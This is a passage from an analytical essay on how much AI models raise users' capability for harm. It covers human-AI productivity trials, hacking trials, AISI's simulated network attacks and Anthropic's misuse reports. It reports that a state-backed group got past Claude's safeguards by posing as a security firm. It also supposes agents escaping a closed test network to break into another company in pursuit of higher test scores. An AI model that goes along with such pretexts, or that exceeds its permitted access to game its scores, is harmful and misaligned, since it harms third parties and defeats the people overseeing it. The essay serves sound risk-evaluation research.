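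Participants in these trials did not choose their tasks. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if they really wanted to know the answer, and they tried to reduce this problem by paying a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer. An attacker has a stronger motive and can keep asking for weeks. This should reduce some of the losses, since a person who gets an unclear answer can supply the missing detail in the next message. Persistence helps less when the person doesn't know that something has gone wrong.

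Attackers also select themselves, so the average trial participant is a poor guide to how much a model would help them. Suppose nine people in ten gain 2 points from a model and the tenth, who is unusually good at working with AI, gains 30. A trial on a representative sample would find an average gain of 4.8 points. If the people who attempt an attack with AI mostly use it well already, the relevant figure is closer to 30, but nobody has shown that they do. Wanting to do harm doesn't make a person good at judging what a model needs to know, and someone who hides their purpose to avoid a refusal has to leave out context that would have improved the answer.

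The models are another reason for caution, since GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B all date from 2023 or 2024. A newer model that asked for missing information unprompted would depend less on the user's perspective-taking, which could narrow the differences between users. The questions were also short, while a biological or cyber attack takes many steps, and describing a problem badly can set the user back at each one. The effect sizes are therefore unlikely to carry over. The finding that a model's own score is a poor predictor of people's gains is more likely to, because the novices in the biology studies showed the same pattern.

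A misuse trial could test this directly. Hong and colleagues looked at whether experience with AI changed how much novices gained in the laboratory, but experience is only a rough indicator of ability. Researchers could instead give every participant a short set of harmless questions before the trial, some to answer with AI and some without, and estimate θ and κ for each person. They could also keep the model fixed and vary the way people work with it, as Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) did in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* with 388 employees of a large retailer, who all had the same AI tool but different structures for using it. Both steps would help to estimate what a more skilled user, or one with a better interface, could get from the same model, without requiring researchers to recruit an attacker.

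## When help lowers performance: developers, entrepreneurs and misled biologists

A model can leave people worse off than they would be without it. The formula gain = c × (1 − b) − l × b predicts that this will mostly happen to people who are already good at the task, since they have little to gain and a lot to lose. Experienced programmers in a 2025 trial fit that prediction, but in a trial with small businesses in Kenya, the weaker performers lost and the stronger ones may have gained. Who loses seems to depend on the cause of the loss. The programmers lost time to prompting and checking, the business owners seem to have picked the wrong advice from a mixed list, and some biologists in a third study believed something false.

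### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 open-source software developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

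The coin toss assigned tasks instead of people, so each developer worked both with AI and without it. The researchers measured the change in completion time:

S = (mean time with AI ÷ mean time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time.

| Estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
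| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On average, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers came away thinking it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be a little harder, and the 19% corrects for that.)

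Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it himself.

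The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar. A developer setting up Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when somebody changes the code) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours, while the maintainer of some very specialized code saw no way for the AI to do better than he could. Becker and colleagues call the evidence for the link with familiarity moderate, and they collected the ratings only in the second half of the study. Still, it suggests that the same person can gain from a model on one task and lose on the next. Developers who had used Cursor, the AI tool, before the study slowed down about as much as the others.

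### After 2025

The 19% figure describes the tools of early 2025 and no longer seems to hold. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI changed completion time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

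Developers had become reluctant to work without AI, which complicated the study. Some declined to take part, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial can report a slowdown even when AI saves time overall. Suppose ten tasks would each take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for three and adds 10% to the other seven. AI then saves 8% overall, but a trial that lacks the first three tasks will report a 10% slowdown. METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the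 developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, but the staff had chosen which tasks to give the agent, and the times without AI are guesses. In a survey, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, and the developers in it were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The survey covered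 different people and measured value rather than speed, but METR itself doubts the size of the reported gains. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested business advice from GPT-4 on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food joints. About half could ask an AI assistant for advice over WhatsApp as often as they liked, and it usually replied with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used. The researchers surveyed everyone about their revenue and profits three times before the assistant became available and four times in the two months after.

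The average effect was 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16, which on its own would suggest that the assistant made little difference. The researchers had planned in advance to split the sample at the median of earlier performance. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version since accepted by the journal *Management Science*, the assistant lowered the weaker half's performance by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger half's by over 15%. The difference between the two effects is just over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the 2024 version.

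The loss is better established than the gain. In the appendix to the published version, Otis, Clarke and colleagues correct for testing several effects and report a P value of 0.02 for the weaker group's loss and 0.09 for the stronger group's gain. Frequent use of ChatGPT before the trial made no detectable difference to the effect.

The stronger entrepreneurs don't seem to have asked better questions. Otis and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a person's messages whether they belonged to the stronger or the weaker half, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the assistant's answers. The two groups differed in what they did next. Among the weaker performers, access to the assistant raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising by about 12 percentage points, from 39%. A price cut lowers revenue if it brings in no new customers.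 The stronger performers reported more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a later article for managers, attributes the losses to weaker performers lacking the judgment to filter out generic or misleading advice. That is plausible, but the trial can't establish it, because the researchers randomized only access to the assistant, not which advice people followed. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, and a struggling shop may cut prices because it can't afford to do anything else.

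Several earlier trials found that AI helps weaker workers most. Rembrand Koning, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, offers an explanation in Charter. In many of those trials, workers edited the AI's output and submitted it as their own, so a weak writer could hand in a good draft. In Kenya, the AI only gave advice, and the entrepreneurs still had to decide what to do and carry it out. An attacker who asks a model which of several approaches to pursue is in the same position as the entrepreneurs, while one who asks for a finished piece of code is closer to the workers in the earlier trials.

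### Biologists and an unfamiliar hazard

Users can choose badly when a model gives them a mix of good and bad advice, but Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, studied a question on which the model's first answers were mostly wrong. He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict the consequences of a hazard that specialists had analysed but not yet published. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone.

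The group with the model averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the other group averaged 43.5. This difference is not statistically significant, and it could hardly have been, because the higher-scoring group had only two people. If one of them had scored 30 points lower, the averages would have been equal. An old magazine article scored 36 on the same marking scheme, so the model had not brought the biologists close to the right answer.

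In the conversations, the model often made a false claim early on. Most participants largely accepted what it first told them, and those who believed the false claim overlooked several considerations that depended on it. Esvelt, who had helped to write the unpublished analysis, then questioned the same model. He tried not to give it any of the answers, and he asked it to give examples, extend its claims and reconsider them, whether or not they were correct. The model's summary of that conversation scored 80. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 5 under similar questioning and never corrected its false claim.

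The jump from 28.5 to 80 came from changing the user. It may overstate what good questioning can do, because an expert who knows the answer also knows which tangents to avoid, and Esvelt acknowledges that he may have given something away. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the marking, and may have favoured a summary written by the same model. Still, general training in biology was not enough to get past the false claim.

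### Freedom to ignore the model

The losses in these studies are puzzling because nobody had to follow the model's advice. A person who has a model and may ignore it can do everything that a person without one can do, so having it should never make them worse off. Becker and colleagues raise this argument, saying that a developer who wants to be productive would be expected to stop using AI if they saw it slowing them down.

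To see what the argument assumes, let g be the amount that using the model adds on a particular task, so that g is negative where the model does harm. A user who knows g in advance uses the model only when g is positive, and gains on average

E[max(g, 0)]

which is never below zero. A user who relies on the model every time gains E[g], which can be negative. The difference between the two is

E[max(g, 0)] − E[g] = E[max(−g, 0)]

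or the average loss from the tasks where the model hurts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), which treats AI as reliable in some places and unreliable in others, reaches the same result for the value of knowing where the unreliable places are. Suppose a model saves 20 minutes on half of all tasks and costs 30 minutes on the rest. The user who can tell them apart saves 10 minutes per task on average, and the user who always relies on it loses 5.

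People lose on average only if they can't tell good help from bad and also misplace their trust in the model. A user who can't tell which tasks the model helps with, but knows that it adds 5 minutes on average, will leave it alone and lose nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives an example in which the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the figure is 70% may rely on it too much, while one who believes it is 60% does more by hand. The second worker misses some possible gains, but this kind of caution can't make anyone do worse than they would have alone.

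Users also need to judge their own ability accurately, because they are choosing between the model's answer and their own. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* reports an experiment in which people with a more accurate view of their own skill gained more from AI than others of equal ability. People of low ability who knew it improved the most, by nearly 10 percentage points. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) examines 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Those who were more accurate unaided tended to improve less with AI, and this pattern became clearer once Martin accounted for how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

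Even afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, which is the false belief the argument requires. They weren't poor judges in general. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and they rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, so they could often recognize bad code. But they misjudged whether asking the AI for code had been worth the time. Developers learn this slowly from experience, because they do each task only once and never find out how long it would have taken the other way, which is the unobservable Y₀ again. With about 15 tasks each, ranging from minutes to hours, nobody could have noticed a 19% difference just by paying attention.

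A Kenyan shopkeeper faces the same obstacle, because profits change for many reasons besides the last price cut. The biologists had no feedback at all within their hour.

A measured loss can have explanations other than false beliefs. Some developers found working with AI less tiring, and a person may reasonably accept slower work if it is easier. Some also said that being in a trial had led them to use AI more than was sensible. And a user may accept a loss now to learn a tool that will help later, although Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The argument that a loss reflects false beliefs therefore holds only for people who want the outcome that the researchers measure, who feel free to put the model aside, and whose losses and gains both occur during the trial.

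### Bad help as a protection

Models might make some attackers less dangerous by misleading those who can't judge their answers. This has probably already happened in a small way, since models often gave novices in the eight-week laboratory trial the wrong DNA sequences. But there are several reasons not to rely on this effect.

Losing time does little to stop an attacker. METR's developers took 19% longer with AI but still finished their work, and an attacker slowed by as much may still succeed. People who think a model helps them may also be more likely to attempt an attack. If that belief doubled the number of attempts while the model's bad advice cut each attempt's chance of success by a fifth, successes would still rise by 60%.

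Weak performers can also lose while strong ones, who are more likely to succeed at something difficult, gain. In the Kenyan trial, mean monthly profit after the assistant's arrival was almost the same for both groups, at about 26,000 shillings, according to the appendix. But the standard deviation was 34,083 shillings among people with the assistant and 27,924 among those without it, a difference of 22%. Before the assistant arrived, the difference was only 3%. A few very profitable businesses could account for much of this change. A wider spread in ability would raise the risk from misuse even if the mean stayed the same. If ability follows a bell curve and an attack needs a level two standard deviations above the mean, about 2.3% of people reach it. Widening the spread by 22% raises that to about 5%.

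Accidental errors also become rarer as models improve. A developer could instead introduce errors deliberately, by having the model give plausible but false answers to dangerous requests. In principle, this could hinder misuse more than a refusal would. A refused user knows they have no answer and can rephrase the request, try another model or search the web, so they lose some time but are otherwise back at their baseline. A user who trusts a false answer does worse than that baseline and may take weeks to discover the error. Safeguards may not hinder people much in any case. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that most participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards.

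None of the trials described so far has compared deliberate falsehoods with refusals, so the case for deliberate falsehoods rests on what happened when models were wrong by accident. Users could also detect the false answers. Novices in that study often checked one model against another, and an attacker who had heard that models give false answers on purpose would have more reason to do so. An expert would recognize many false answers unaided, so the method would mainly stop people who were least likely to succeed anyway.

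Honest users would suffer most of the harm. Suppose that one in 10,000 people asking about biology is planning an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million people, it would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 others, so the model would mislead roughly 110 honest people for every attacker. A student or vaccine researcher who is refused an answer can ask a colleague, but one who receives a convincing falsehood may act on it, which can be dangerous in a laboratory. Once people knew that a model sometimes gave deliberately false answers about biology, they would also have less reason to believe its warnings about unsafe procedures.

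Researchers could measure both sides of this in a trial with harmless tasks, such as repairing a machine or debugging a program. They would randomly assign people to a model that answers properly, one that refuses or one that misleads. Everyone would have the internet and several days, and the researchers would record how many finish and how many notice that something is wrong. Including some experts would show whether false answers stop anyone who could have succeeded alone.

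## Cyberattacks: whether more autonomous AI makes the user matter less

In most of the trials described so far, a model gave advice and a person did the work. The person could lose the benefit by asking badly, believing a false answer or failing to carry out a good one. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network carries out the steps itself, so an unskilled user has fewer chances to spoil the result. Uplift should therefore depend less on the user as models become more autonomous. Cyberattacks are a good test of this idea because nearly all the work happens on computers, so a novice doesn't need the hands-on skill that laboratory work demands.

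### Hacking with a chat assistant

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Meta ran with 62 of its employees to assess Llama 3 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 models. Half were experts in offensive security, which means attacking systems to find their weaknesses. The other half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each participant spent an hour trying to take control of a practice machine using only a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and the model. The model had no safeguards, but it was a chatbot with no connection to the practice machines, so participants had to copy text back and forth.

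Meta divided each exercise into four phases, ending with full control of the machine. The 31 novices completed 32 of a possible 124 phases without the model and 39 with it, a 22% increase that chance could easily explain (P = 0.34). The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, a difference that chance could explain even more easily (P = 0.75). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

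Practice could also explain the novices' improvement. Meta randomized the order of the two machines, but everyone worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second. A novice who had spent an hour learning how such an attack works would probably do better on the next one even without the model, while an expert had less to learn from an easy exercise. A group that worked without the model in both hours would have shown how much people improve through practice alone.

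Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, compared with 17 of the 31 experts. These impressions were almost uncorrelated with the time people saved. One expert complained that the model slowed the work by offering more help than the task needed.

Llama 3 would not have been much use in a cyberattack without a person. When Meta had it attack a simulated target without human help, it could map the network, but all its attempts to exploit weaknesses failed.

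Some newer studies of hacking with human participants come from education. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examines how close AI can bring a novice to the level of entrants in a national hacking competition, and reports signs that AI speeds up the novice's progress. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) uses competition data to study how results vary with the AI's autonomy. People who enter such competitions want to learn to hack, whereas an attacker may prefer to leave everything to the model without learning anything.

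### Attacks without a person at each step

Two years after Meta's trial, a model could complete a whole simulated attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, built a simulated corporate network for testing models. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from the first scan to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

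In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, as Shah reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). If the two versions were equally good, chance would still give the newer one a lead this large about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed that attack before, so this is better evidence of progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI thought in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

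These results are for an easy target. The simulated network had no defenders or security software to detect an intruder, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and let it process up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit. The success rate of 3 in 10 therefore applies to a model whose user can provide a target, a way in and a large token budget.

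### When the AI does a share of the work

A simple formula shows what greater autonomy does to uplift. Let a be the share of the work that the AI does, H(u) the success rate that a user of type u brings to the rest, and M the model-alone score. Then

Y₁(u) = (1 − a) × H(u) + a × M

If H(u) is the same as the user's unaided success rate, Y₀(u), subtracting Y₀(u) from both sides gives

uplift = a × (M − Y₀(u))

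Suppose M is 60%, novices succeed 2% of the time unaided, and experts succeed 70% of the time. These numbers are invented.

| Share done by the AI (a) | Novices' success rate | Experts' success rate | Novices' uplift (points) | Experts' uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 65% | +29 | −5 |
| 0.9 | 54% | 61% | +52 | −9 |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | +58 | −10 |

Greater autonomy makes the user's skill matter less to the success rate but more to uplift. As autonomy (a) rises, the gap between novices' and experts' success rates shrinks from 68 points to zero, while the gap between their uplifts grows from zero to 68 points. With a fully autonomous model, both groups succeed equally often, but novices gain more because they start from a lower baseline.

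This would make uplift easier to measure. When a is close to 1, evaluators can find M by testing the model alone and Y₀ by testing people without AI, so they don't need a trial of people working with the model. When a is small, as in Meta's trial, the model-alone score is a weak predictor of what people will achieve with the model.

The experts' loss of 10 points would probably not last, since an expert who knew that the model was worse could ignore it. An expert might also use it to attack more targets. Suppose that each attack takes 20 hours of human work without AI but only one hour of supervision with it. In 100 hours, an expert working alone can attack five targets and expects 3.5 successes. With the AI, the same expert can attack 100 targets and expects 60. A novice who can supervise just as well also expects 60, compared with 0.1 alone. The expert gains 56.5 successes and the novice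 59.9, so their uplifts are almost equal when we count successes. The ratios still differ greatly, at about 17 for the expert and 600 for the novice. Our conclusion about whether autonomy makes the user matter less to uplift can therefore depend on whether we measure success per attempt or the number of successes.

### Criminals and spies

Anthropic's reports on the misuse of Claude give some idea of who uses AI in real attacks. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who fraudulently obtained jobs at technology companies to raise money for their government. They appeared unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without AI. If these assessments are right, the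 users' unaided success rate was close to zero, so nearly all of their results were uplift.

The best-known criminal case in that report fits this description less well. One person used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations in about a month and demanded ransoms of $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude helped choose which data to take and how much to demand. But Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. The case is better evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a team than that it lets a novice do the work of an expert.

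Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which the company detected in September 2025, to a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions: when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

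The 0.85 figure is a share of the labour, not of the reasons for success, so it doesn't give the value of *a* in the formula. It also covers only tactical work, which leaves out the software that the group built to divide attacks into small tasks and pass them to many copies of Claude. The group also had to get past Claude's safeguards, which it did by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now carry out similar attacks, which is plausible but was not tested by this campaign.

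Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes smaller operations that worked in a similar way. In one, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) targeted 42 organizations and broke into at least 14. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Criminals, the hacktivist and a Russian espionage group used similar methods, and Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

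We would expect to see this if results converge as a rises, but it shows only Y₁. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that people cause with AI, yet it can't observe what the same attackers would have done without AI. The hacktivist may already have been a capable programmer. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases, so novices whose attacks failed would rarely appear. A collection of striking successes will look much the same whether one in 100 novices succeeds or half do.

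### Skill among banned users

A larger set of cases reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each user a risk score based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation there.

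The low correlation fits the view that skill now matters less, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and it might have been just as low before models could act for themselves. Skill is also hard to judge from an account's activity, because a novice with a good model may look like an expert. Finally, the sample excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch, probably including some of the most skilled users.

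Most of these users were not running autonomous attacks. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. The typical banned user was therefore closer to the participants in Meta's trial, who asked an assistant for help, than to GTG-1002. That may be changing, since the share of users with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

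They also found no clear difference in risk between people who used Claude through a chat window, a coding tool or their own software. The school experiment in Turkey did find very different gains from two interfaces to the same model, but it assigned students an interface at random, whereas the attackers chose their own and 80% of them used Claude Code. An attacker who gets good results from a chat window may have picked it because it suits the task.

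GTG-1002 stood out because it could build software that let Claude carry an attack from one stage to the next. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques. The user's skill still mattered, but it was skill in organizing AI agents rather than in hacking. Anthropic reports that anyone can now download free software that does much of the same job, so this advantage may not last.

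### What still depends on people

The formula assumes that a good model can make up for poor human work. That holds if a mistake only reduces the amount of stolen data, but some mistakes ruin the whole attack. Suppose the AI's part succeeds 60% of the time and the attack also needs a few human decisions, with novices getting them all right 20% of the time and experts 90%. Novices succeed 12% of the time and experts 54%. If the novices' unaided rate is 2%, as before, their uplift is 10 points, compared with 52 in the earlier table when the AI did nine tenths of the work. The experts' advantage would be just as large if the human decisions took only ten minutes.

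How far this applies depends on how good the model's recommendations are. The people behind GTG-1002 reviewed Claude's findings before approving the next stage. If Claude was nearly always right, a novice who approved everything would have done almost as well, but if the operators often had to overrule it, their expertise was essential. Anthropic does not report how often they overruled it, so we cannot tell which was the case.

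Claude's output did give the group reasons to say no. It included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the group had to check it carefully. A novice can check a password in seconds by trying it, whereas a novice biologist may wait weeks to find out that a protocol is wrong. It is harder for a novice to judge whether a stolen document is valuable. A government's spies know which secrets their government wants, but a beginner with the same documents may not recognize the important ones.

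Money and persistence can matter even when the AI does everything. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs, as Mythos Preview did in April. A user who can afford one run has a 30% chance of success, while an equally skilled user of the same model who can afford five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵), provided the runs are independent and the first failure doesn't alert the victim. M therefore depends on what the user can spend as well as on the model. Some attackers avoid the cost by stealing access to AI. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's accounts.

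People also differ in which models they can access. According to Anthropic, one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to obtain an unreleased version of Claude, without success. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos-class models in the period it covers. The attackers it describes used less capable models than the one that completed AISI's simulated attack, so their cases don't show what a novice could do with the most autonomous models.

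Some of the work still happens outside the computer. An extortionist has to collect the ransom without getting caught, and an attacker may need physical access to a machine that has no outside connection. Anthropic found that even in the most autonomous operations, people chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step, so greater autonomy does not always mean greater harm.

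Intent determines who attempts an attack, and therefore the weights, p(u), in the average, but it doesn't change how much a model helps a given type of user, t(u). If running an attack becomes as easy as typing a request, people who would never have spent years learning to hack may try it. The attackers would then include more novices, whose uplift is largest when the AI carries out most of the attack.

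### An attack without an attacker

All of these cases involve somebody who wanted the attack, but an autonomous model could also cause harm that nobody intended. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding tool and accidentally produces a working means of attack. Their risk score adds its components instead of multiplying them, so such a case still counts even though the user's malicious intent is effectively zero. More autonomous models might go further. For example, a company might test its agents' hacking skills on a closed network, and the agents might get out and break into another company's systems because they expect this to raise their test scores.

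Uplift would be the wrong measure for such an attack because it compares what users achieve with and without a model, and no user was trying to break into the other company. The testers would not have gained anything they wanted, even if we treated them as the users and said that their success rate at attacking that company rose from zero. Recording no uplift and concluding that the model added no danger would also be misleading.

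A more useful measure is how often agents cause serious harm that nobody asked for. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once in every million hours of running an agent. Running 1,000 agents for a week takes 168,000 agent-hours, so we would expect about 0.17 incidents. That number rises with the number of agents and the time they run, even if every user is honest. This average can understate the danger because agents that communicate may act together.

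People still affect this risk, but as supervisors rather than attackers. They decide what the agents should do, how to score them, which networks they can reach and who watches them. A careless operator could therefore be more dangerous than a careful one, even if they are equally skilled and neither wants to cause harm.

The two kinds of harm can also occur together. A criminal might direct an agent at one company, and the agent might break into another on the way without being told to. A trial that measured only whether the criminal reached the intended target would miss the second break-in, so an evaluation of autonomous models has to record what the agents did as well as what their users wanted. For the same reason, a safety policy needs thresholds for what a model can do autonomously as well as for uplift.

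## Stairs and guns: what an object lets a particular person do

Psychologists studied how an object's uses depend on its user long before anyone measured this for AI models. In the 1960s, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, begins with the ground. A surface supports an animal if it is flat, level, and large and rigid enough for the animal's size and weight. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a horse. Similarly, a ledge at an adult's knee height is a seat for the adult but not for a small child.

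Affordances depend on the user, but they are not a matter of opinion. Earlier psychologists held that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords mailing letters, and that a person's needs change only how much attention that person pays to it. Similarly, a model can help a chemist just as much whether or not the chemist wants to do harm.

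A postbox lets people mail letters only where there is a postal service. Likewise, what a model lets a novice biologist do depends on whether anyone will sell them reagents. A table of conditional effects that lists only users' training and experience leaves this out.

### Steps and legs

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren turned Gibson's idea into a measurement. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes how he showed short and tall people steps of various heights and asked whether they could climb them. For each group he found the critical height, which people judged climbable half the time. It was greater for the tall group, but in both groups it was about 0.88 times leg length.

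Warren explained the ratio with a simple model of the body. Let L be the length of the whole leg, L₁ the upper leg and L₂ the lower leg. A climber stands on one straight leg, so the hip is at height L. The other foot rests on a step of height R, which puts that knee at R + L₂. If the knee bends as far as it can, the thigh folds back down from the knee to the hip, so the hip is also at height R + L₂ − L₁. Setting the two heights equal gives the highest step the person can climb:

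R = L + L₁ − L₂

If the leg consists only of its upper and lower parts, L = L₁ + L₂ and the limit is 2L₁. A ratio of 0.88 means that the upper leg is 44% of the leg's length. Tall and short people have roughly the same proportions, so the same ratio applies to both.

For example, someone with 80-centimetre legs can climb a step of up to about 70 centimetres, and someone with 95-centimetre legs can climb one of up to about 84. Only the second person can therefore climb a 77-centimetre step. The ratio of the step's height to leg length is 0.96 for the first person and 0.81 for the second. This ratio predicts who can climb the step, but its height alone doesn't.

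The ratio of step height to leg length works less well when people differ in more than size. Researchers who later studied older adults had to add leg strength and flexibility to the model.

Warren also found that people preferred the step height that took the least energy to climb, which was well below the highest they could manage. Most uplift trials record whether people finish a task, and fewer record how much effort it takes. A model that halves the effort without changing the success rate could still matter, because an attacker could try twice as often.

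### Difficulty divided by skill

To build a similar measure for uplift, we could replace the height of the step with the difficulty of the task, and leg length with the user's skill. Item response theory, which Riedl and Weidmann used to separate ability alone from ability with AI, already contains such a ratio. In their model, the log-odds of success alone are θ − d, where θ is the person's ability and d the difficulty. If we write A for e^θ and D for e^d, this becomes

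odds of success alone = A / D

A novice with skill A = 1 facing a task of difficulty D = 4 has odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance of success. An expert with A = 10 has the same chance on a task with D = 40, because difficulty divided by skill is 4 in both cases. Similarly, a tall person and a short person may face steps of different heights but the same ratio of step height to leg length.

This ratio predicts how well people do without a model. To test whether it also predicts uplift, researchers could give novices easy tasks and experts hard ones, chosen so that both groups succeed 20% of the time alone. They would then give both groups the same model. If both groups now succeed 50% of the time, the ratio is enough to predict uplift. If novices reach 50% but experts reach 70% because they catch more of the model's mistakes, uplift also depends on something the ratio leaves out. None of the trials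 described so far matched people and tasks this way.

The ratio would probably fail this test. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with the same ability alone can differ in their ability with AI, κ. Two such people face the same ratio on the same task and still gain different amounts. We could add a second number, B = e^κ, so that the odds of success with AI are B / D. The odds ratio for having the model is then

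(B / D) ÷ (A / D) = B / A

The difficulty cancels out, so the model should multiply a given person's odds of success by the same amount on every task, which seems unlikely. In the eight-week laboratory trial, the estimated odds ratio was about 1.8 for keeping cells alive and slightly below 1 for assembling DNA. Both estimates are rough, but the models often gave wrong advice about the DNA, which would explain a difference. A model can make one task much easier without helping with another that is equally difficult for people.

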